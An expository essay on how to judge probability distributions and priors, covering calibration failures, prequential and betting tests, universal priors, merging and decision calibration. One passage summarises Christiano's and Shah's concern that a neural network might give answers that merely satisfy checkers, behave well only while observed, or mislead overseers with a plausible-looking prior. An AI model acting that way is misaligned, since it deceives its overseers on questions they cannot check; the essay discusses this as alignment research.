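Oakes, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, shows that any coherent forecaster can be miscalibrated by imagining weather that depends on the forecast. The chance of rain is the forecast plus one half for forecasts up to one half, and one minus the forecast for higher ones, so it never equals the forecast. For example, it rains on about 80 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and on about 20 percent of the days with an 80 percent forecast.

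Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, describes a simpler version without chance, in which it snows exactly when the forecast is below one half. Forecasts below one half are therefore always too low, and all the others are too high. The forecaster is not even "high-low calibrated", which requires calibration only within each of two groups of days, those with forecasts below one half and the rest.

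This rule produces an alternating sequence against the coin-watcher. The first four forecasts are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5, so the first four digits are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The original example is the mirror image, 1, 0, 1, 0, which a similar adversary could have produced by choosing a 1 whenever the forecast was one half or less. But the coin-watcher passes the high-low test on the original example, because its forecasts there never drop below one half, which puts all the tosses in one group. It fails on 0, 1, 0, 1, where the forecasts fall into two groups.

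Ordinary weather does not respond to forecasts, so it matters how common such sequences are. Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecasting system fails the high-low test on uncountably many sequences, and that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable system fails. He concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability." Dawid replied that the sequences that defeat every computable system must still be sparse in some sense, because any computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero.

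Belot strengthened Schervish's result by showing that failure is topologically typical. His proof uses a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a sequence.

1. On each of her turns, the second player adds a 1 if the forecast is below one half and a 0 otherwise. Every digit she adds differs from its forecast by at least one half.
2. Her digits push the average error up for the low forecasts and down for the high ones. She continues until one of the two averages is more than about a quarter away from zero.
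3. However good the earlier forecasts were, she needs at most about three times as many digits as the players have already written.
4. She does this on every turn, so at least one of the averages returns to a quarter or more infinitely often and cannot settle at zero.

There are only as many computable forecasters as whole numbers, so a single sequence can be typical with respect to all of them. Every computable forecaster therefore fails on such a sequence.

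Dawid's reply and Belot's theorem are both correct, but they measure size differently. Dawid uses the forecasters' own probability, which was already in dispute. Under Belot's measure, the sequences that ordinary coin tosses produce are also rare. Neither measure indicates which sequence will occur. Belot writes that if poorly behaved priors deserve suspicion, "every prior is under a cloud". A standard that every prior fails can't separate good priors from bad ones, so calibration is useful only as a test on the actual record.

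### Calibrated without knowing anything

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game in which Nature is the adversary. A forecaster that does not randomise will always do poorly on some data. Foster and Vohra showed that, by randomising, a forecaster can bring its forecasts as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the data.

The forecaster can choose its forecasts using only its own record. One procedure uses a list of possible forecasts, such as 0, 10, 20 percent and so on up to 100. For each, the forecaster tallies the number of snowy days that followed that forecast, minus the number the forecast implied. The tally for 0 percent can never be negative, and the tally for 100 percent can never be positive. If some tally is exactly zero, the forecaster uses that value. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring values where it has snowed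 too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one.

Suppose the tallies are +6 for 40 percent and −3 for 50 percent. The forecaster says 40 percent with probability 1/3 and 50 percent with probability 2/3, so that the weighted tallies cancel (6 × 1/3 − 3 × 2/3 = 0). On average, snow then worsens one tally about as much as it improves the other, and so does a dry day. The errors therefore grow much more slowly than the number of days, and a finer list of percentages makes the remaining error as small as desired.

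This works only if Nature chooses the weather before the forecaster makes its random choice because, as Belot points out, randomising makes no difference if the weather can depend on the announced forecast. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, proved that the best guaranteed error in the usual game shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of days, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many days.

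The procedure requires no knowledge of meteorology, so good calibration on such a test does not show that a forecaster knows anything about the weather. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates the problem with an example in which rainy and dry days alternate. One forecaster gives a 100 percent chance of rain on rainy days and 0 percent on dry ones, while another says 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

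To measure the difference, Foster and Hart use the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). It is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

To calculate the parts, an inspector groups days with the same forecast into bins. The calibration score is the average squared gap between a bin's forecast and its frequency of rain. The refinement score measures how mixed the weather is within the bins. In the long run, the perfect forecaster scores 0 on both, while the one who always says 50 percent has a calibration score of 0 and a refinement score of 0.25. A third forecaster, who says 75 percent on rainy days and 25 percent on dry ones, has a refinement score of 0 because each bin contains only one kind of weather, and a calibration score of 1/16 because the forecasts are too close to 50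 percent.

The coin-watcher's Brier score approaches 0.25, but how it splits into calibration error and refinement depends on how the forecasts are binned. If forecasts are rounded to the nearest percent, nearly all of the score is refinement, as it would be if the agent had noticed nothing. If forecasts are left exact, nearly all of it is calibration error, because tiny variations in the forecasts separate the ones from the zeros perfectly, even though the agent hasn't learned which are which.

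Foster and Hart also show how an onlooker can improve on someone else's poorly calibrated forecasts. The onlooker replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. If it has rained on 40 percent of the "70 percent" days so far, the onlooker says 40 percent. If the forecaster uses a fixed list of values, this eventually lowers the Brier score by the full calibration score, even if an adversary chooses the weather. By this measure, recalibration improves a forecaster's performance, though Dawid had worried that it might not. A coherent forecaster still can't recalibrate their own forecasts.

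How much a forecaster must know to pass a calibration test depends on which groups of tosses the inspector checks. To be calibrated both on the tosses after a 1 and on those after a 0, for example, a forecaster would have to predict the alternating coin almost perfectly.

### Reliable in which situations?

Philosophers have a similar standard for beliefs. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it, or the process that produced it, tends to be right across relevantly similar situations, whether or not the believer can tell. Beddor extends this idea to priors. He notes that Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew had already applied reliabilism to credences, but objects that their accounts let an agent break the laws of probability and still have fully justified credences.

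Beddor scores a prior by its average accuracy across the relevant situations. One of his measures of accuracy is one minus the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the credence and the truth. Suppose there are two relevant situations, one rainy and one sunny. A credence of 0.9 in rain has an accuracy of 0.99 in the first and 0.19 in the second, for an average of 0.59. A credence of 0.2 averages 0.66, and the best credence, 0.5, averages 0.75. In general, the most reliable credence in a claim is the fraction of relevant situations in which the claim is true. Matching the frequency is therefore the ideal again, although Beddor requires agents only to come as close to it as they can.

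This approach also requires choosing which situations are relevant. They might be those most like the actual one, or those in which conditions are normal for the agent's faculties. Beddor considers a benevolent demon who arranges the world, and all nearby possibilities, to fit a person's absurd prior. The prior is reliable in nearby situations but not in normal ones, which contain no demons. Beddor leaves open which kind of situation should count.

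Suppose the relevant situations for the coin-watcher are two worlds where the coin alternates, one starting with a 1 and the other with a 0. Before the first toss, the coin-watcher's credence of one half that toss 101 will be a 1 is the best available, and its average accuracy is 0.75. The problem is how it learns. Beddor also scores rules for updating, and shows that in straightforward cases the most reliable one starts from an even spread over the relevant situations and applies Bayes' rule. An agent that did this would know the whole sequence after one toss, so its accuracy on toss 101 would be 1. After 100 tosses, the coin-watcher's credence is still one half, and its accuracy is still 0.75.

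## Is a distribution bad when a rival predicts better?

After 100 alternating tosses, the coin-watcher still thinks heads and tails are equally likely on the next toss, while someone who had noticed the pattern would be nearly certain of the result. An onlooker can compare their records to see who has predicted better. The onlooker needs a rival's predictions to do this, but doesn't have to decide how to group the tosses or which situations are relevant.

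### Judging only the forecasts

Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, called this approach "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". His prequential principle, which he restates in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, is that people should judge a forecaster only by the forecasts it issued and what then happened, not by how it arrived at those forecasts or what it would have forecast if events had gone differently.

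This excludes some familiar tests. Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, point out that a significance level usually depends on the forecaster's whole distribution, including its probabilities for records that never occurred. For example, to calculate that 99 switches had a chance of about 2 in 10^29, an inspector has to know what probability the coin-watcher would have given every other arrangement of the digits. Checking calibration on the tosses that follow a 1, or comparing two forecasters' scores, requires only the actual forecasts and outcomes.

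The principle therefore applies even to a weather forecaster who follows no explicit method. But it doesn't determine which score to use, and two reasonable scores can rank the same forecasters differently. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid told Vladimir Vovk that it was "a rather vague principle" and more of a "meta-principle".

### The log score as a running total

The log score has a useful property here. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a forecaster's total penalty over n tosses is

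L = −log₂ P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

where P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) is the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole record at the start.

The coin-watcher gives any particular record with r ones in n tosses a probability of r! × (n − r)! / (n + 1)!. For 100 alternating tosses this is

50! × 50! / 101! ≈ 1 / (1.02 × 10^31)

and the total penalty is about 103.0 bits.

Let the rival be the dependent model, with its uniform priors on what follows a 1 and what follows a 0. Fifty tosses follow a 1, and all of them are zeros. Forty-nine follow a 0, and all of them are ones. The rival therefore gives the record a probability of

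1/2 × 1/51 × 1/50 = 1/5,100

and its total penalty is about 12.3 bits.

The difference is 90.7 bits and keeps growing. After 1,000 tosses, the coin-watcher's total is about 1,005 bits and the rival's is about 19. As Dawid notes, this comparison makes sense even if neither forecaster's model is true.

### Betting against a forecaster

Betting can convert bits, which are abstract, into money. Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, proposes that anyone who doubts a forecaster should bet against them. The forecaster must sell any payoff for what they think it is worth on average. The gambler starts with $1 and never risks more than they have left.

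Suppose the gambler believes the rival's forecasts. Before each toss, the gambler spends the whole stake on tickets that cost $1 each and pay q/p dollars, where p is the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome and q is the probability the rival gave it. The agent considers this a fair price. Before the fourth toss, for example, the agent gives probabilities of 3/5 to a 1 and 2/5 to a 0, while the rival gives 1/3 and 2/3. A ticket pays 5/9 of a dollar on a 1 and 5/3 of a dollar on a 0, so the agent values it at 3/5 × 5/9 + 2/5 × 5/3 = $1.

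| Toss | Outcome | Agent's probability for it | Rival's probability for it | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | $1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | $1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | $1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 2/5 | 2/3 | $2.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | $3.33 |
| 6 | 0 | 3/7 | 3/4 | $5.83 |

Each toss multiplies the gambler's stake by q/p, so after n tosses an initial dollar has been multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the rival's probability for the whole record divided by the agent's. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the difference between their log scores, so the dollar doubles 90.7 times in 100 tosses and becomes about 2 × 10^27 dollars. Shafer recommends betting this way because it gives the fastest expected growth over many rounds for someone who believes the rival.

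The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the forecaster's probabilities are right, the chance that such a gambler's stake ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k, however long the game lasts. Against the coin-watcher, the gambler passes $20 on the ninth toss. If the agent were right, the chance of ever reaching $20 would be at most 5 percent. Kadane had complained that Dawid never specified which finite record should count against a forecaster. The stake measures the evidence after any number of tosses, though it doesn't supply a sharp cut-off, and the gambler can stop at any time without invalidating the test. Like any coherent agent, the coin-watcher will still prefer its own forecasts.

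*Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (Williams, 2026) uses this bet to interpret models of nerve cells in mice. The models predict how often a cell fires from the direction of the animal's head, and the gambler bets against a baseline that assumes a constant rate. For a cell that responds strongly to direction, the stake reaches $20 after about 120 milliseconds of recording on average. For a moderately responsive cell, it takes about 11 seconds. For a third cell, the model's own probabilities imply that the stake will slowly grow, but on new data it slowly shrinks because the model fitted noise in its training data.

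A gambler can also discredit a forecaster without having a good theory. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes researchers who used file-compression programs such as zip to test random number generators. If a program shortens 1,000 supposedly random bits to 900, this is equivalent to multiplying a stake by 2^100 when betting against the hypothesis of fair coin tosses, but it doesn't show that the program describes how the bits arose.

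A gambler's failure doesn't show that a forecaster is good either. On the repeating sequence 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, the rival that uses only the previous toss has a log loss of about 105 bits over 100 tosses, two more than the coin-watcher. A gambler who bet with the rival's forecasts would finish with 25 cents, although every toss is predictable. A rival that used the previous two tosses would have a log loss of only about 21 bits.

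### A rival that includes every other rival

One way to avoid choosing a rival is to combine as many as possible. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains how this works. Give each forecaster i in a list a positive weight wᵢ, with weights that sum to at most one, and let the mixture's probability for a record x be

M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking logarithms,

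−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ Pᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ)

so the mixture's total penalty exceeds forecaster i's by at most log₂(1/wᵢ), on every record of every length. When the coin-watcher's prior includes the dependent model with a weight of one in a million, for instance, this limit is about 20 bits. The enlarged agent incurs about 32 bits on the 100 alternating tosses instead of 103.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture of all computable forecasters, called a universal prior. A forecaster whose shortest program is k bits long has a weight of roughly 2^−k, so the universal prior loses to it by at most about k bits.

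Suppose the best rival needs a program of 1,000 bits, about as long as 125 characters of text. After a million tosses, the universal prior's extra penalty averages at most 0.001 bits per toss, which hardly matters. But if the rival predicts every toss perfectly, the universal prior could do no better than a fair-coin forecast for the first 1,000 tosses and still satisfy the guarantee. A gambler with the rival's forecasts could multiply a stake by about 10^301 over those tosses. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect anyone who has to make an important decision after a few hundred observations.

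The size of the constant also depends on the programming language. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), who favour the approach, admit in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that for any short record and any continuation, some language makes the universal prior predict that continuation. They propose putting existing knowledge in front of the data, so that the record is no longer short. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) lists "the constant fudges in all results" among the approach's problems.

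*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) develops this idea by measuring program length relative to all the information the forecaster already has. It proves that a rival can then predict better only to the extent that its code contains further information about the data. A program that already contains next year's sports results would predict them better, but losing to it doesn't make the forecaster's distribution bad, because nobody could have written that program.

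They also argue that no amount of data can supply the initial preference for some hypotheses over others. Suppose an unknown rule maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range, and we learn that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit these facts, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values at 0. A learner with no preference among the rules has therefore learned nothing about the value at 0. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help, because the same counting argument applies to what the next problem will be like.

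No program can compute a universal prior. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the basic argument in 1963. Suppose each digit depends on a computable forecaster's prediction, like the snow in Belot's example, so that the forecaster never gives the actual digit a probability above one half. A computer can generate this sequence, so some computable rival predicts it perfectly, while the forecaster incurs a loss of at least one bit on every digit. Computable approximations exist, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) argues that they undermine the usual answer to the problem of language. That answer is that universal priors based on different languages converge as data accumulate, but the approximations do not always converge.

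### When do two forecasters come to agree?

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main result about convergence between forecasters in 1962. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, state it for two countably additive distributions P and Q over infinite sequences. If every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, then the two merge with probability one under Q. That is, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event, including events in the infinite future, shrinks to zero. So if Q describes how the data arise, P's forecasts become accurate. The condition is also essentially necessary for merging.

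Suppose a second coin-watcher starts with a prior that favours heads, and after r heads in n tosses forecasts heads with probability (r + 2)/(n + 3) instead of (r + 1)/(n + 2). The second watcher starts at 67 percent and the first at 50. After 100 alternating tosses they are at 50.5 and 50 percent, but neither has detected the alternation, so their agreement shows only that they started with compatible assumptions.

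The coin-watcher and the rival that looks one toss back do not merge. The coin-watcher is certain that, in the long run, ones will follow ones as often as they follow zeros, while the rival gives this probability zero. After 100 alternating tosses, the coin-watcher gives a 1 a probability of 50 percent and the rival gives it 98 percent. Both give every finite record a positive probability, so doing that isn't enough for merging. An agent whose prior includes both models satisfies the condition for merging, and the coin-watcher and the rival are each certain that this agent's predictions will converge to their own.

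Merging also affects whether a tester can expose a bluffer. Pomatto and colleagues imagine a tester who asks a supposed expert for a complete distribution in advance and wants honest experts to expect to pass. If the tester accepts distributions that are not countably additive, a bluffer can probably pass any such test, whatever happens, by choosing a distribution at random in a suitable way. If the tester accepts only distributions that merge with every compatible one, there is a test that any bluffer can fail. So giving up countable additivity, which Elga proposes and which lets Bayesians be humbler, can also make them harder to test.

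### Questions whose answers never arrive

All these comparisons need observed outcomes. Suppose two agents make identical forecasts about the alternating coin but disagree about a second coin that nobody will ever look at. One gives heads a 90 percent probability and the other 10 percent. A gambler's stake never changes, because both agents gave the same probability to everything that anyone observed.

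The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks this limitation makes neural networks dangerous. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that a network's design and training make it more likely to fit some patterns than others, and these tendencies act as a prior. Christiano calls it the "wrong" prior because it does not capture what people believe.

A network might learn to answer questions accurately, or it might learn to give whatever answer looks best to the people checking. If people can recognise the right answer, both policies produce it and get the same score. They differ on questions nobody can check. Christiano argues that the second policy may be simpler, since it needs only information people can verify, so a network may well favour it. He also worries that a network with some unrelated goal could predict well while that served the goal, and stop once nobody could check its predictions.

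Christiano thinks universal priors have a similar problem. Picking a program at random is a poor way to form beliefs, and an intelligent reasoner could work out a better prior. Suppose describing such a reasoner takes 500 extra bits but its prior saves 800 bits on the data. The universal prior will then favour the reasoner by a factor of 2^300, and the universal prior's answers to questions nobody can check will depend on what the reasoner wants.

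His proposal is to learn a prior that people endorse. Let Z be a set of background assumptions that people can read, such as some methods for forecasting trends and estimates of important quantities. People judge how plausible Z is, and how likely each answer y to a question x would be if Z were true. Models learn to imitate both judgments, so that a computer can search for the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y given x and Z)

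over questions with known answers. The second term is a log score with its sign reversed, and the first is a charge for implausible assumptions. An assumption that people consider a thousand-to-one shot costs about 10 bits, so it has to improve the predictions by more than that. People then use the chosen Z to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns to imitate them on the rest. The network has to generalise only from a random sample to similar questions, while human reasoning connects the old questions to the new ones.

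Beth Barnes, who has worked on the idea, thought the direction was right but said researchers did not have "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work". To compete with an ordinary network, Z might have to hold as much information as the network does. Christiano first hoped a second model could represent a huge Z and show people small parts of it, but he later became less optimistic.

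*Notes on Learning the Prior* examines an objection by Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, who doubt that people could estimate how probable a very large Z is. Suppose Z contains 1,000 statements, each 99 percent likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all are true is about 0.004 percent, but if they must be either all true or all false, it is 99 percent. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how the statements are related, and people can consider only a few at a time.

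Judging the statements in small groups doesn't solve this. Suppose someone rolls a four-sided die, and consider the claims "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". The probability that any given two are both true is 1/4, and the probability that all three are true is also 1/4. If the last claim is replaced with "2 or 3", the probability for each pair is still 1/4, but all three can never be true together. Someone who sees only the probabilities for pairs cannot tell these cases apart, and a dishonest system could exploit this to make an impossible Z look plausible.

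Shah also points out that training a network to generalise as people do gives it an incentive to do so but does not guarantee that it will. A power-seeking network could still imitate people's answers for as long as this was useful. Even a network that imitated people faithfully would copy any errors in their prior, and no outcome would reveal errors about questions that nobody can check.

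## Is a distribution bad when acting on it goes badly?

The log score penalizes a given error equally whether a surgeon relies on the forecast or two friends bet on it. People who use forecasts usually care more about how the errors affect them than about the score. The philosopher Frank Ramsey made this concern central in *Truth and Probability* (1926), one of the founding works on subjective probability. He used the betting argument for coherence, but he also wanted to know which coherent beliefs are reasonable.

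Ramsey thought the human mind works by general rules or habits. The highest ideal would be to have only true opinions and be certain of them, but he considered this "more suited to God than to man". He therefore asked which habits are best for people to have, and judged a habit by whether it leads to the truth or to the most useful degrees of belief. He called this a kind of pragmatism.

One of Ramsey's examples is a person who, on seeing a yellow toadstool, always believes to some degree that it is unwholesome. Ramsey held that the best degree of belief is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome, so the most useful belief matches the frequency. For a single decision, though, a belief only has to be accurate enough to lead to the right choice. Suppose a wholesome toadstool is worth $1 to a forager and an unwholesome one costs $9, so that eating pays if the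 chance of harm is below 10 percent. If 5 percent of the toadstools are unwholesome, a forager who eats them gains 50 cents each on average. A forager who puts the chance of harm at 1 percent does exactly as well as one who puts it at 5, because both eat, while one who puts it at 20 percent doesn't eat and misses the gain. But a forager who might face any values for the gain and the loss needs to believe the true proportion to be sure of making the better choice every time.

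### Good enough for a decision

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, turned a similar idea into a test called decision calibration. Suppose a hospital buys a program that looks at a photograph of a patient's skin and gives probabilities for seven conditions. The hospital has a loss function ℓ(y, a), which is the cost of taking action a when the condition is y. For each patient, it takes the action with the lowest expected loss according to the program. The program is decision calibrated if the average loss it implies matches the average loss the hospital actually incurs:

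average of ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p)) = average of ℓ(Y, δ(p))

Here p is the program's forecast for a patient, δ is the rule that turns forecasts into actions, Ŷ is a condition drawn at random from the forecast, and Y is the patient's actual condition. The equation must hold for every loss function in a chosen set, paired with every rule that is best for some loss function in that set.

If the program's estimates of expected loss are right for every rule in the set, the hospital knows in advance the average loss from its decisions. This is valuable because hospitals often never learn what happened to their patients. The hospital also can't do better with any other rule in the set, because its own rule has the lowest expected loss according to the program.

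This test needs much less data than full calibration. A program that rounds its probabilities to the nearest 10 percent can give 8,008 different forecasts for seven conditions, and full calibration requires that, after each forecast, every condition occurs as often as predicted. For decision calibration, only differences that could change a decision matter. When Zhao and colleagues tested a standard image classifier on skin lesions, the true loss from deciding whether to treat was generally much greater than the loss the classifier predicted. After they recalibrated it for decisions, the two losses nearly matched, but the decisions improved only slightly.

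Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, use a version with one test for each available action. If someone takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 40 percent, the average forecast must match the frequency of rain on the days she takes it, and also on the days she doesn't. They prove that if the forecasts pass both tests, treating them as true gives her the best guaranteed average result of any policy that uses only the forecasts.

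If the forecasts meet only weaker conditions, a more cautious policy has the better guarantee. In an experiment on bike-sharing data, the cautious policy did slightly worse than the trusting one under ordinary conditions, with an average utility of 0.463 against 0.474. When the researchers altered the outcomes to hurt the trusting policy as much as the known conditions allowed, the cautious policy did better, with 0.412 against 0.393.

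### An opponent and a shopkeeper

Suppose the coin-watcher names a price before each toss for a ticket that pays $1 if the result is a 1, and agrees to buy or sell one ticket at that price. An opponent who knows the pattern buys a ticket for 50 cents before every odd-numbered toss and collects $1. Over 100 tosses, these purchases earn $25. The opponent also sells a ticket before every even-numbered toss, for 67 cents, then 60, then 57 and so on, and never has to pay out. These sales bring in another $25.97. The coin-watcher expected to break even on every trade, but it has lost about $51.

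Suppose the ones are rainy days and the zeros are dry days, and a shopkeeper sells one umbrella on every rainy day. After watching one season of 100 days, the coin-watcher expects 50 rainy days in the next, so the shopkeeper orders 50 umbrellas. He sells them all. He would not have earned more by knowing which days would be rainy.

This depends on what the shopkeeper wants. If being one umbrella short costs him nine times as much as having one left over, the agent's uncertainty about the total starts to matter. Its forecast has a standard deviation of about 7, so the shopkeeper orders 59 umbrellas and has nine left over. Someone who knew the pattern would still have ordered 50.

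Decision calibration gives similarly mixed results for people who use the coin-watcher's forecasts. Someone who acts only when the forecast is above 70 percent never acts. The forecasts imply that she will miss about 51 ones in 100 tosses, and she misses 50. But someone who makes the earlier even-money bets, putting a dollar on a 1 whenever the forecast is above one half, loses $50, although the forecasts imply a total gain of about $1.95.

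An agent that always said 50 percent would pass both tests, but the informed opponent could still win $50 from it, because the definition covers only decision rules that depend on the forecast and the opponent uses other information. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster can pass by always giving the overall average, so they also require their recalibration method not to increase the squared error of the forecasts it starts with.

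### The lever that the agent never tries

The coin-watcher at least sees the results that count against its beliefs. Consider an agent that pulls one of two levers each round. The first has always paid 0.2, and the agent is sure it will keep paying that unless the agent tries the second. The agent gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that trying the second lever even once means earning zero forever, whichever lever it pulls afterwards, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the second lever always pays 1.

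The agent's probabilities give the second lever an expected value of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 per round. The first lever is worth 0.2, so the agent stays with it. Both hypotheses predict 0.2 whenever it pulls the first lever, so the evidence never changes their probabilities. The second lever actually yields 1, and the agent earns 20 units in 100 rounds when it could have earned 100.

The agent is certain of receiving 0.2 and always does, so it is perfectly calibrated and its log loss is zero. The losses it predicts for its own actions also match the losses it incurs. The hospital's choice of treatment doesn't affect what condition a patient already has, but the choice of lever determines which outcome anyone will see. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) points out that in such cases it is unclear even which guarantee the forecasts should meet.

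*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a close parallel in medicine. An imagined hospital wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy, so it builds a model to predict who will live for six months and treats only the patients with the best prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from patients who would have benefited. They now die even sooner, and the model separates long survivors from short ones better than before.

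In this example the model's percentages for the untreated patients would become too optimistic, so a calibration check could detect a change. It wouldn't show whether the change was good, because a model's predictions of heart attacks also become wrong when they help doctors prevent the attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting where doctors previously treated everybody or nobody, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed patients' outcomes. The lever agent's forecasts similarly stay accurate because they never lead it to do anything new.

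### Bad universal priors

A wider prior does not solve this problem. AIXI, a theoretical agent Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses a universal prior over every environment a computer program could describe and takes the actions with the highest expected future reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that some universal priors make AIXI as stubborn as the lever agent.

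They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, and that it discounts future rewards enough that their total weight is finite. A policy π is a rule that chooses an action after every history. A universal mixture ξ is a weighted average of all the environments, each with a positive weight. Let V(h) be the average future reward expected under ξ, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the agent keeps following π after history h.

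The theorem applies to any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0. It guarantees another universal mixture ξ′ under which π's next action is the only optimal action after every history h that is consistent with π and has V(h) > ε.

The proof constructs a new environment, ν. It behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π, and gives zero reward forever after the agent does anything else. Leike and Hutter then define

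ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

This new mixture has four relevant properties.

1. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees. Their relative weights therefore never change, and ν keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε).
2. Any other action earns zero under ν and at most 1 under ξ. It is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
3. Following π is worth V(h) under both ν and ξ, and this is more than ε.
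4. The agent therefore follows π, and never finds out whether ν was wrong.

With ε = 1/9, the shares are 90 and 10 percent, the same as the lever agent's. The first lever's 0.2 is above 1/9, so the agent stays with that lever.

ξ′ predicts almost as well as ξ. Its total log loss exceeds ξ's by at most log₂(2/ε) bits, or about 4.2 bits for ε = 1/9, by the previous section's bound for mixtures. No similar bound limits how much reward the agent loses by acting on ξ′ instead of ξ.

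Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior because the agent will stick to any policy that yields enough reward. For example, if the agent earns a point for each digit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than random guessing. The agent may know what the next digit is, but it expects to be punished forever if it predicts that digit.

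The result has exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward predicts digits well, because no threat about the distant future can deter it. Bayesian agents also do well if they know that no mistake in their environment is permanent and they look further and further ahead as time passes. Otherwise, the problem affects Bayesian agents in general if their designers can choose the weights freely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, extends the proof to classes of environments that don't include the mixture itself.

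Perhaps nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that it should count as unnatural, but they report that nobody has succeeded in defining a natural one. Requiring a prior's programming language to be easy to translate into some reference language doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the reference language.

Another reply is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. The lever agent would pick the hopeful hypothesis one time in ten and soon discover the better lever. But if the trap were real, the agent would be just as likely to fall into it. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that eventually does well on average in every computable environment, but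 must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Whether the lever agent should explore depends on whether the trap exists, which it can't safely find out by itself.

### Whose utility counts?

The coin-watcher's prior benefits the opponent. Anyone who judges a distribution by its results has to specify whose results matter, and a forecaster with many users can't satisfy them all equally. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) notes that even a calibrated forecast can be more useful to one person than to another.

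*TypedBench* (2026) studies AI models that make routine decisions, such as how urgent a support ticket is. A company can accept a model's top answer, or use the model's probabilities to choose the priority with the lowest expected cost. When setting a priority too low was the costlier mistake, using the probabilities cost more than accepting the top answer for the two most accurate models but less for the weaker ones, so a ranking by accuracy would not have shown which models' probabilities were worth using.

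A forecaster could try to protect every user instead of choosing among them. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes calibration decision loss, the most that any user could lose by trusting the forecasts, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces a measure that bounds the harm to any user and that an inspector can estimate from a fairly small sample.

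But if the pragmatist standard has to cover everyone, it loses most of what distinguished it from the frequency standard. *Three Types of Calibration* proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and a forecaster that uses finitely many values, decision calibration for every possible trade-off between the two kinds of error is the same as ordinary calibration. As in Ramsey's toadstool example, someone who might face any trade-off needs the true frequency. The two standards therefore differ only if somebody has decided which decisions matter.

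The usual theory also assumes that users want the highest average payoff. Many people would accept a lower average to avoid a small chance of ruin. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends decision calibration to such users, but the forecaster still has to know what kinds of loss they care about.

### Luck and merit

Yudkowsky's agent with a 0.9 prior for winning the lottery might buy a ticket and win. Ramsey's approach largely handles this case because it judges habits rather than single beliefs, and a habit of buying tickets because of such a prior would lose money over many lotteries. Decision calibration likewise concerns average losses over many cases.

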